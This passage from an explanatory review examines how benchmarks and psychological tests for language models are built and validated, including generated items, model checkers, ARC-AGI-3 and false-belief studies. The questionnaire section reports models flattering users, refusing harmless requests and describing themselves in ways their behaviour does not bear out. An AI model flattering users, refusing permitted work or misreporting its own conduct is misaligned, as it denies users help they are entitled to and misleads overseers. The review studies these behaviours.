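The problem also occurs when a model newer than GPT-4 Turbo writes the items. In the Romanian grammar test by Popa and colleagues, large models scored higher on the pairs written by Claude Opus 5.5 than on the linguists' pairs. For small models the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. Popa and colleagues trained some models from scratch on up to 10 million words of captions from children's videos, and all of these scored one to four points lower on Claude's pairs, as did the trigram models. Claude's sentences may be easier for large models because they resemble the web text on which those models train, which the models trained on captions have never seen, though Popa and colleagues did not test this.

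Two studies report no loss. In *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), a group of models produced new counterparts to problems from GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. Five students compared 100 new problems from each set with the originals and judged 93 of the GSM8K problems and 94 of the MATH problems equally difficult. When they saw a difference, they more often judged the new problem harder. In *CHIMERA* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote mathematics and physics problems, which two other models ranked above problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by human experts.

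Neither result settles the matter, because both rest on judgments made by inspecting the problems. The researchers in Gill and colleagues' study also judged the generated items favorably, but the items proved easier when models answered them. In *CHIMERA*, the judges were models from the same two companies as the writers, and they ranked overall quality rather than difficulty. A fair test would give the old and new problems to models and people who had seen neither. Still, a new version of a mathematics problem can keep the steps of the original, so it has less room to become easier than a reading question written from scratch.

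Asking a strong model for hard items may not help much, because it can't reliably tell which items are hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models sort questions from a large reading and writing test by difficulty. All the models struggled with the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than data from real test-takers showed. A small language model predicted the levels better.

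### Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

OpenAI's models gained on all CondaQA measures in the table, while Llama and Qwen did not, possibly because an OpenAI model had written the questions. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that models have an advantage on their own test items in machine translation. When a model wrote the texts to translate and also graded the translations, it ranked itself first. Each model's style made its texts similar even when the prompt demanded variety, and the texts alone were enough to raise its score.

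Other results are evidence against a home advantage for models on items written by their own company's models. On DROP, Llama gained as much from the generated questions as GPT-4o did. For *DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, three models from different companies each wrote 684 items, and models did not do significantly better on items from their own company. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models had to find what was wrong with a text, the home advantage was between −0.5 and +2 percentage points for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

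The difference may lie in the task, since code either works or fails, while a translation's score depends on a judge's taste. But the lack of a home advantage shows only that no company's models gain more than the others. If all large models learn from similar text, items written by any one of them could be easier for all of them, and comparing the companies would not reveal it. *DevBench* makes a similar point about code, where the models' training data overlap heavily.

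### Sentences for experiments with people

Psychologists could also test human readers with generated sentences, judging the sentences by whether they produce a known effect. Alzahrani (2025) tried this in *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli* with an effect on reading speed. Learners of English should read "a diligent student" faster after a phrase of the same form, such as "a kind teacher", than after "a teacher who is kind".

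ChatGPT wrote 16 sentences of this type. Ten native speakers and ten learners rated them as more acceptable than 16 sentences written by psychologists. But when 31 learners read ChatGPT's sentences phrase by phrase, the expected effect did not appear. They took 982 milliseconds to read the second phrase when the forms matched and 1,018 when they differed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

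This seems similar to Gill and colleagues' result with human readers, since the sentences were rated highly but didn't produce the intended effect. The experiment shows that high ratings don't guarantee an effect, but it doesn't show that the sentences failed because of who wrote them. The original study found its effect only by comparing two kinds of first phrase in combination with two kinds of second phrase, and Alzahrani tested only half of that design. The original readers were also all native Chinese speakers, while Alzahrani's had nine different first languages. Nobody read the psychologists' sentences under the new conditions, so we don't know whether those would have produced the effect either.

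Models can also replace the people who rate how plausible each sentence is in a pretest before the real experiment. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, compared GPT-4's ratings with human ones on four sets of sentences. One of these, Chow's role-reversal set, pairs sentences such as "The park ranger documented which eagle the hunter had shot" with versions that reverse the roles. On this set, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, almost as closely as two halves of the human raters agreed with each other (0.94). GPT-4's ratings cost about two cents per sentence.

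GPT-4 was good enough to filter out implausible sentences, but not to make sure that the two sentences in a pair were equally plausible, which an experiment comparing "The nurse fetched the patient" with "The nurse fetched the intern" requires. Its ratings still correlated highly with people's, but half of Chow's sentences describe absurd events, such as eagles shooting hunters, so a rater who only separates the absurd from the normal would also correlate well. The pretest is most useful for detecting small differences in plausibility, where GPT-4 was least reliable.

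### Models as checkers of minimal pairs

Checking grammar items poses a similar problem. Most labels are right, so a checker is useful mainly for catching the few that are wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna as checkers. The test used 348 English pairs from the human check of BLiMP, a grammar test built from templates, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. A label counted as rejected if at most half of the judges chose the sentence that was meant to be correct, which happened for 19 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 French pairs (6.6%).

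In the forced-choice task, the models saw both sentences and picked the more natural one, as the human judges had. In the rating task, they scored each sentence alone from 1 to 5. To find out how many human judges a model can match, Tang and Qu shuffled the judges of each pair 1,000 times, took the first one, three or five as a panel, and used the remaining judges as the standard for both panels and models. The table gives the English results, and its last column shows how many of a checker's objections were justified.

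| Checker | Agrees with the majority | Rejected labels found | Objections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three judges | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Five judges | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, forced choice | 95% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude, forced choice | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 94% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini, rating | 90% | 39% | 19% |

In the forced choice, the models agreed with the majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they missed at least four in five of the rejected labels. This is possible because so few labels are bad. A checker that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time while missing every rejected label.

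The judges' own detection rate looks low and barely changes with the size of the panel, probably because most of the rejected pairs split people roughly in half. For example, exactly half of the judges chose the intended sentence between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". A single judge objects to such a pair about half the time, but none of the models objected to this one. Strong models follow the linguists' key more closely than ordinary speakers do, as Hu and colleagues had found with Dentella's sentences. This helps the models pass a grammar test but makes them poor at finding where speakers disagree with the key.

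The rating task found more rejected labels but also wrongly flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of people supported, depending on the model and the language. Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, but this was no better than a single judge. In French, the forced-choice models found 38% to 46% of the rejected labels, close to one judge's 50%, but agreed with the majority less often than five judges did. The English figures are based on 19 pairs, so the gap between the best model and a panel of three people could be due to chance.

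### The pairs that a model throws out

A checker that made random mistakes would do little harm, since losing a few good pairs at random barely changes the average score. To test whether the mistakes were random, Tang and Qu ran ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on all the pairs. Among the pairs that people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those flagged using Gemini's ratings than on those accepted. Each of the ten models scored lower on the flagged pairs under all seven ways of checking.

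The effect on a score follows from simple arithmetic:

gain in score = share of pairs removed × (score on the pairs kept − score on the pairs removed)

In French, Gemini's filter removed 426 pairs, a quarter of the test, but people rejected the labels of only 85 of them. The filter raised the score of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters from 87.9% to 94.4%, while removing only the pairs that people rejected raised it to 91.0%. Over both languages and all ten models, the filter raised scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random.

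Tang and Qu's explanation is that the checker and the test-taker learned from similar text. If a correct sentence contains an unusual word, the checker rates the sentence as unnatural and flags the pair, while the test-taker gives the sentence a low probability and gets the pair wrong, so deleting the pair removes one of the test-taker's errors. One French pair describes a painter skilfully using oil, acrylic and watercolour, which one sentence calls "les matériaux" (materials) and the other "les médiums". Of the native judges, 92% chose "matériaux", but all seven checkers flagged the pair and eight of the ten models preferred "médiums". Filtering with these checkers would delete a clear case in which models differ from speakers of Quebec French.

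Shared blind spots do not account for all of the 18.9 points, because pairs that a person objects to are also hard for models. Pairs flagged by a single judge but supported by the others were 13.7 points harder, and those flagged by a majority of three were 21.7 points harder. The forced choice gives better evidence of shared errors. In that test, the models flagged about as many pairs as a three-judge panel, and their pairs were another 6 to 10 points harder. Tang and Qu showed that checkers and test-takers make errors on the same sentences, but did not directly test the explanation.

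They repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, fixing the method before they saw any results. Flagged pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, but removing them raised scores by only 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The formula explains most of the difference between Dutch and French, since the filter removed 9% of the Dutch pairs and 25% of the French ones. Filtering by model gave the same average score as filtering by people in Dutch and English, and a score 3.4 points higher in French.

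The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with at most 2 of the 45 possible pairs swapping places under any filter Tang and Qu applied. A test checked by a model can therefore still show which of two models is better at grammar, but it makes all of them look closer to mastery than they are. Gill and colleagues found larger changes in ranking on CondaQA, where the generated test replaced every question and was much smaller. It is unclear whether the effect holds for the strongest models, since Tang and Qu tested none above 9 billion parameters. Larger models may get fewer of the flagged pairs wrong, or the same ones as the checker if their training text is more similar to the checker's.

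Tang and Qu advise test makers to send the pairs a model flags to several native speakers instead of deleting them, because many will be sound, and those are the pairs on which models fail. This recovers good pairs but doesn't find the bad labels that the model fails to flag, which in English were at least 80% of all bad labels under the forced choice. To find those, people also have to judge pairs that no model flags.

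## Tests built for questions that only models raise

The generated reading questions and grammar pairs imitated tests that people had already written, but some questions about language models have no existing test to imitate. Psychologists have no reason to study whether a literate adult notices that a sentence ends in a question mark, or how often someone adds unrequested disclaimers. Because there is no expert material for these questions, the complaint that new datasets sacrifice its quality has little force here. But the writers of such tests also can't rely on a tested design, so they need other evidence that their items work.

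### Whether models know what words look like

A model trained only on text receives numbers that stand for tokens, never the letters themselves. Lee and Lim (2024) argue in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* that such a model lacks part of what people know about language. They compare it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room, and she seems to learn something new when she first sees red.

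Lee and Lim's H-Test has ten tasks. In each one, the model reads examples labelled A or B and then labels a new item. In one task, the A items end with a punctuation mark ("Lion in the kitchen House!") and the B items have it elsewhere ("Insect! in the studio Book"). In others, the A items are palindromes, rhyming words or sentences with a stray capital letter. Each task has 200 test items, half of them A, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Lee and Lim never state the rule, because a model could answer "Does this sentence start with a vowel?" from memorised facts about spelling. They also gave the A and B items the same structure, and made both ungrammatical in some tasks, so that a model could not use grammar to tell them apart.

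With 50 examples per task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged 52%. Meta's Llama 2 scored 49% with 13 billion parameters and 45% with 70 billion. Step-by-step reasoning mostly lowered scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which were also trained on images, scored about 75%, but an open model with added image training scored only 55%. Lee and Lim say they cannot explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so well.

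The human comparison is limited. Four undergraduates each read a different number of printed examples per task and had three minutes to state each rule. All four got all ten rules right. Lee and Lim report this as a perfect score on H-Test, but the students never labelled a test item. They were also told that the groups differed by "a linguistic rule", a hint missing from the model prompts that Lee and Lim print. The hint matters because a model may otherwise attend only to meaning. When the model Command wrote out its reasoning about "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella.", it discussed nature and tranquillity and never mentioned the full stop.

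The models may therefore have failed to find the rule, whatever they knew about how words look. One task supports this suspicion. Its A items contain the same word twice in a row, yet GPT-3.5 scored 50.5%, and 49.5% after training on 1,000 more examples. The repetition is present in the text itself, so lack of vision can hardly explain these scores. A control task with a rule about meaning, such as telling animals from tools, would have shown whether the models could find any rule in this format.

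The format also lets models pick up a wrong rule, because the labels in the printed prompts alternate strictly between A and B. A model that continued the alternation would give every test item the same letter and score exactly 50%. Command scored exactly 50% on seven tasks and 100% on the other three. The 100% scores contradict the claim that text alone cannot teach these things. These results appear in the appendix, while the paper's main table lists only a smaller version of Command, which scored 47%.

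Lee and Lim ran their newest models in June 2024. Models have since become far better at finding a rule from a few examples. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Current models would probably do well on H-Test too. But their success would be weak evidence about Mary's problem if they had learned from pictures as well as text.

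### Causal fallacies without human answers

De Langis and colleagues credit Lee and Lim with collecting human data, and name studies that collected none. One is by Joshi and colleagues (2024), who made a new dataset on causal fallacies, such as concluding that one event caused another because it happened first.

Logic can supply the answer key for such a dataset, which is enough to identify a model's invalid inferences. But people commit the same fallacies, so the answer key can't show whether the model reasons worse than people or differently from them. A 40% error rate could reflect a defect of language models or match the ordinary human error rate.

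Human answers would also show how readers understand the items. Someone who reads "She took the pill. Her headache went away" will normally infer that the pill helped, since writers rarely mention two events together for no reason. This inference is a fallacy only if the question is about what the text proves, rather than what it implies. The same problem arose with the stories about unfinished events, where people's answers often differed from the theory's predictions.

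### Personality questionnaires

The need for new material is clearest with questionnaires, because those written for people have failed when researchers gave them to models. The best-known questionnaires measure the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. People rate statements about themselves from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer reverses those ratings before averaging them with the rest.

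Models tend to agree with whatever statement they get. Suppose a model rates both "is talkative" and "is reserved" 5 out of 5. Reverse-scoring turns the second rating into 1, so the average is 3 and the model looks moderately extraverted. A moderately extraverted person gets the same score by answering 3 twice.

The second failure is that a model's answers may not group into traits as people's do. People who call themselves talkative usually also call themselves outgoing, but may or may not call themselves organised. *Factor analysis* groups statements by such correlations, and with people it recovers roughly the five expected traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews several studies in which models' answers did not form these groups, even when each scale looked consistent by the usual statistic. An "extraversion"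 score for such a model averages answers that do not form one group. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying issue construct equivalence, meaning whether a trait such as personality is the same thing in a model as in a person.

Other studies had found that models' questionnaire answers do not match their behaviour. Contreras points out that this could be because models' self-reports are uninformative or because human traits are the wrong terms for describing models. A questionnaire about things that models do could distinguish between these explanations.

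Contreras started from twelve tendencies that researchers had already observed in models, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and elaborating without being asked. Each tendency had 20 statements to rate, about half of them reversed, and 5 short scenarios with four options, for 300 items in total. The statements use "I tend to" instead of "I feel", so they concern observable behaviour. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five groups containing 100 of them.

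To measure the models' behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each, or 2,500 in total. The requests invited the behaviours in question without requiring them. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. Each of three language models rated every answer except those from its own company's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

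| Trait | What a high scorer claims | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
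| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles, offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-descriptions barely correlated with how people rated them (0.09). Noise in the human ratings can't explain a correlation this low, because even a perfect questionnaire would have correlated with the ratings at about 0.55 to 0.78, given how much the raters varied. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded.

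Only verbosity came close to a match, and even there, a model's claim to be wordy did not predict how many words it wrote (0.12). With 25 models, each figure is also uncertain, and the true value for verbosity could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70.

The new questionnaire would have passed the checks that test makers usually run. Its scales were consistent, and the same five groups of statements appeared in the first 15 runs and the last 15. This agreement is limited evidence for the groups because both sets of runs used the same 25 models, and repeating a question to the same model mostly tests whether it answers consistently. Contreras also ran a better test, leaving out one developer's models at a time. At least 90% of the retained statements stayed in their groups each time, but the verbosity group largely broke up without OpenAI's four models.

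Two other results make the questionnaire look doubtful. The five-group model fitted the data poorly, with a fit index of 0.65 where researchers usually want at least 0.9. The human questionnaires had drawn the same criticism. Contreras also wrote scenarios for the same twelve tendencies, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the statements (correlation −0.07). Contreras concludes that models' self-descriptions are largely disconnected from their behaviour, but the results could also mean that the questionnaire measures its traits badly. A second questionnaire by other writers would help to decide between these explanations.

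This study compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, in place of the decades of validation behind a human questionnaire. The result may depend on who judges the behaviour. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed with the model judges at 0.53 but with people at only 0.18. The evidence for this difference is a single test that barely reached significance (p = 0.04). If the difference is real, a researcher who relied on model judges alone would have declared the responsiveness scale valid.

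### Games that people tried first

The ARC Prize Foundation relied much more on human trials. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the original ARC puzzles, founded it with Mike Knoop. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

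*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes the design rules for the games, which may draw on basic knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals, but contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. To rule out success by luck, the designers had a program play up to a million random moves in each game, and required it to fail every level after the first. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, in which case the games were probably too similar.

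The foundation then paid members of the public to play in San Francisco. They saw each game once, without training, for about 20 minutes. The paper reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. Each person received at least about $115, so the fees alone came to more than $50,000. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

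The foundation means this when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. Players finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder.

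The score for models also needs some unpacking, because it counts moves as well as success:

level score = (moves in the human baseline / moves the model needed)²

The score for a level is capped slightly above 1, which limits the reward for very fast play, and an unfinished level scores 0. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

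In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5%, so it mostly failed even the easy first levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the most common failure, those two later models correctly noticed what a key did to an object but misunderstood the game as a whole.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the test, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to win. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, so it excludes people who got stuck.

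### Two ways of running the same games

These scores come from an adapted setup. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the standard setup was 62.7%, compared with 99.9% on the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its reply. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit into the input. OpenAI had objected in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the test discarded all hidden reasoning after every move and that this made an earlier model look confused. Chollet accepted part of the objection. He allows general settings that every customer can use, but not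 software made to solve the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Lost reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup and 35.2% on the standard one. That setting should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a better record of earlier moves may have helped as much.

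The setup also affects which model scores higher. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's main table, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they are useful for different questions. The standard setup treats all companies' models alike. The adapted setup is the better comparison with people, as with the card-sorting players who could see a record of their moves, because human players remember the reasons for their earlier moves. Neither setup matches the human trials exactly, since the human players had nothing to write notes on.

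Human trials can show that a game is fair to newcomers, but not whether a model has already practised on similar games. The foundation believes that leading models had in effect practised for its two earlier tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation has therefore kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones. This protects against memorised solutions, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format.

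Systems prepared specially for this test can score high. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an offline system. The competition uses its own private games, so this score is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. ARC Prize does not regard even the 99.9% score as proof of general intelligence, partly because every game has fixed rules and a fixed goal.

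## False-belief stories: one ability tested with all three kinds of material

ARC Prize had to invent its games because no existing test for people addressed the same question. Such tests already existed for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want, even when they are mistaken. Researchers have tested it in language models with experiments designed for people, a reused dataset and new ones, often on the same models.

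### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a *false-belief task*, a story in which a character believes something that the reader knows is untrue. In one story, a bag contains popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. She should believe that it contains chocolate, so the reader has to set aside what they know about the popcorn. In a control version, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, so she should believe that it contains popcorn. A model that answers "chocolate" both times is repeating the label without taking account of what Sam has seen.

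Psychologists call this the unexpected contents task. The other classic type is unexpected transfer, also known as the Sally-Anne test. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. John should look for the cat in the basket.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski tested a series of language models on 20 new stories of each type. The models had probably read the classic stories, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones in August 2021. The first GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks, comparable to children of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds, and davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, solved about 90%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged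 as a by-product of learning language.

Kosinski took the children's ages from earlier studies that used other stories, not these 40. Ivanova lists the lack of human participants among the main shortcomings of Kosinski's study.

### Eight small changes

Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the popcorn and cat stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer ("chocolate" in the popcorn story and the cat's original place in the cat story).

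| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The containers for the cat are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
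| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The model also reacted to changes that didn't affect the prompt's meaning. When Ullman asked about the transparent bag indirectly, with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the model preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported that "chocolate" was ahead, and later traced that result to a double space in the prompt.

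Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, he argues, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski's revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, which is weak evidence of how often the model fails. It adds that a model could fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know the word "regatta".

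Kosinski is right that eight examples don't give a failure rate, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to cast doubt on the original claim that the model's right answers came from tracking what characters believe. Transparency also can't explain the errors about the friend's advice or about Mark.

### How the controls lowered the score

Kosinski then added control conditions to every task. In the final test, each false-belief story has three true-belief versions. In those versions of the bag story, Sam looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the truth. Each of the four versions also has a copy with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each of the eight resulting stories, the model completes one sentence about what is really in the bag and one about what Sam believes. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 completions right.

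Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories on the reviewers' advice, and to 20% with the controls. Ivanova gives 35%, probably from an intermediate revision, as Kosinski changed the tasks again in November 2023. The 2024 version in the journal *PNAS* reports 20% for davinci-003 and for ChatGPT-3.5, and 75% for GPT-4, "matching the performance of 6-y-old children". *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still gives the original figures for GPT-3.5, a score of 93% and the level of a nine-year-old.

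The last step, from 60% to 20%, looks like proof that the controls exposed a trick. But it also follows from simple arithmetic. Without the controls, a model needed four right completions per task, and with them it needed sixteen. If davinci-003 had handled each control exactly as well as the false-belief story, and its errors had been independent, it would have solved

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 13% of the tasks.

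Errors on versions of the same story probably cluster, so the expected figure is higher than 13% and could be close to the observed 20%. The fall therefore does not show that true beliefs were harder for the model than false ones. Separate scores for each control would show whether they were.

The scoring also weakens the comparison with children because, as Kosinski notes, it is stricter than in most human studies. A model that gets each completion right 98% of the time, independently of the others, solves only 72% of the tasks, and a six-year-old scored this way would probably also do worse than in the original studies. The age label may therefore understate GPT-4's performance on these stories. A direct comparison requires children to take the same test, as in a 2023 study by Max van Duijn and colleagues. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025),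 that study compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on false-belief stories and non-literal language.

### When the stories became public

GPT-4 still scored 75% after Kosinski added the controls, down from 95%. This would be strong evidence if the stories could not have been in GPT-4's training data, but they were public before the June 2023 version that Kosinski tested. He had posted the first version of the paper on 4 February 2023, Ullman's variations followed the same month, and the paper gathered more than 140 citations in a year.

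Ivanova therefore considers GPT-4's result uninformative. OpenAI may have trained the model on the stories and on Ullman's controls, and outsiders can't check because the company keeps its training data secret. The same problem affects the claim that the ability emerged spontaneously in davinci-003. OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on a range of undisclosed tasks, and the false-belief task is famous enough that it may have been one of them.

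Kosinski answers that the models learned from data collected before September 2021. That cutoff applies to the main body of training text but not necessarily to the later adjustment with examples and human feedback. Kosinski revised the stories again in November 2023, so a model from June of that year had almost certainly not seen their final wording. New names and objects protect a test against memorized text, but a model could still have learned the pattern that such stories follow.

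Kosinski also argues that a memorised solution would not be enough, because the controls and reversed versions need different answers. This argument became weaker once Ullman published examples of such controls. Kosinski adds that exposure is unavoidable and even necessary, because children too develop theory of mind partly through stories about people with differing beliefs. That is a fair reply to the complaint that models have read many stories, but an ability learned from novels would support a different conclusion from one learned from solved test items.

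In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to *PNAS*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to tell whether a model has theory of mind or has only learned from false-belief tasks in its training. A model trained on these tasks should attribute false beliefs to characters in any similar story, even when the container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. They also ask for tasks with "radically different patterns", not just new details. This error is only useful as a test if people who have theory of mind don't make it.

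### People also fail some of the changes

The main study in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave five tests to 250 people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, running each test 15 times per model. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, social blunders (faux pas) and "strange stories" about lies and misunderstandings. To check for memorized answers, the researchers wrote new items for every test already in print, with the same logic but different content. The models did not do consistently better on the published items, so they were probably not reciting them.

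On Strachan and colleagues' false-belief test, people and models were all close to perfect, including GPT-3.5, which solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks. The different controls help to explain the gap. In Strachan and colleagues' true-belief version, the second character moves a different object, so the first character is still right to look where they left their own. This catches a model that names the last place mentioned, but not one that always names the place where the character left the object, because that answer is right in both versions. Kosinski's controls catch the second kind of model too. In one of them, John watches Mark move the cat, so he knows its new location.

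One of the journal's reviewers had objected to the new items for a similar reason. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), the reviewer complains that they all have the same plot, in which one character moves something another has put away, and offers a story about concert tickets. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. After Anna returns, Beth moves them to another pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the old pocket. That answer is not clearly wrong, because the story doesn't say whether Anna was watching.

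After the review, Strachan and colleagues gave four of Ullman's changes to models and to 757 people, using three transfer stories. The GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed two of the four changes. According to the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, people, like the models, tended to say that the character would look in the old place even when the containers were transparent or the object stood on top of them. When the second character had phoned to announce the move, people gave the expected answer, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not.

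Two of Ullman's changes are therefore poor evidence against the models, at least in the transfer story. Someone who left the juice in a glass-fronted cabinet may well go straight there out of habit, and it is unclear whether the question is about her first step or her final choice. People failed the changes in which the character can learn the truth only on returning. The phone call is better evidence, because people passed it.

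Even the phone call is an imperfect test, because the story keeps the sentence "She doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away", although she has heard about the plan. A model that takes this sentence literally will choose the old place. Kosinski's version omits the sentence and puts the call at the end, after the move. GPT-4 gave the right answer for the cat in all 1,000 runs of that version. Testing both wordings on the same people and models would show how much of the failure comes from the sentence.

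The first results from the test of social blunders were also misleading. In one story, Lisa calls the curtains in Jill's bedroom horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't say, which counted as wrong. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. One reviewer interpreted another of the stories as GPT-4 did, and only 78% of people gave the expected answer to it.

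LLaMA2 scored 100% on the original question, higher than people did, but the right answer was always "no". Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new versions, including some that implied the speaker did know, and gave them to another 900 people. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2 did not distinguish stories that implied knowledge from neutral ones, so its perfect score probably came from a tendency to assume that the speaker didn't know. The published test, made by psychologists, lacked a control condition that models need.

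### Seeing the contents and knowing them

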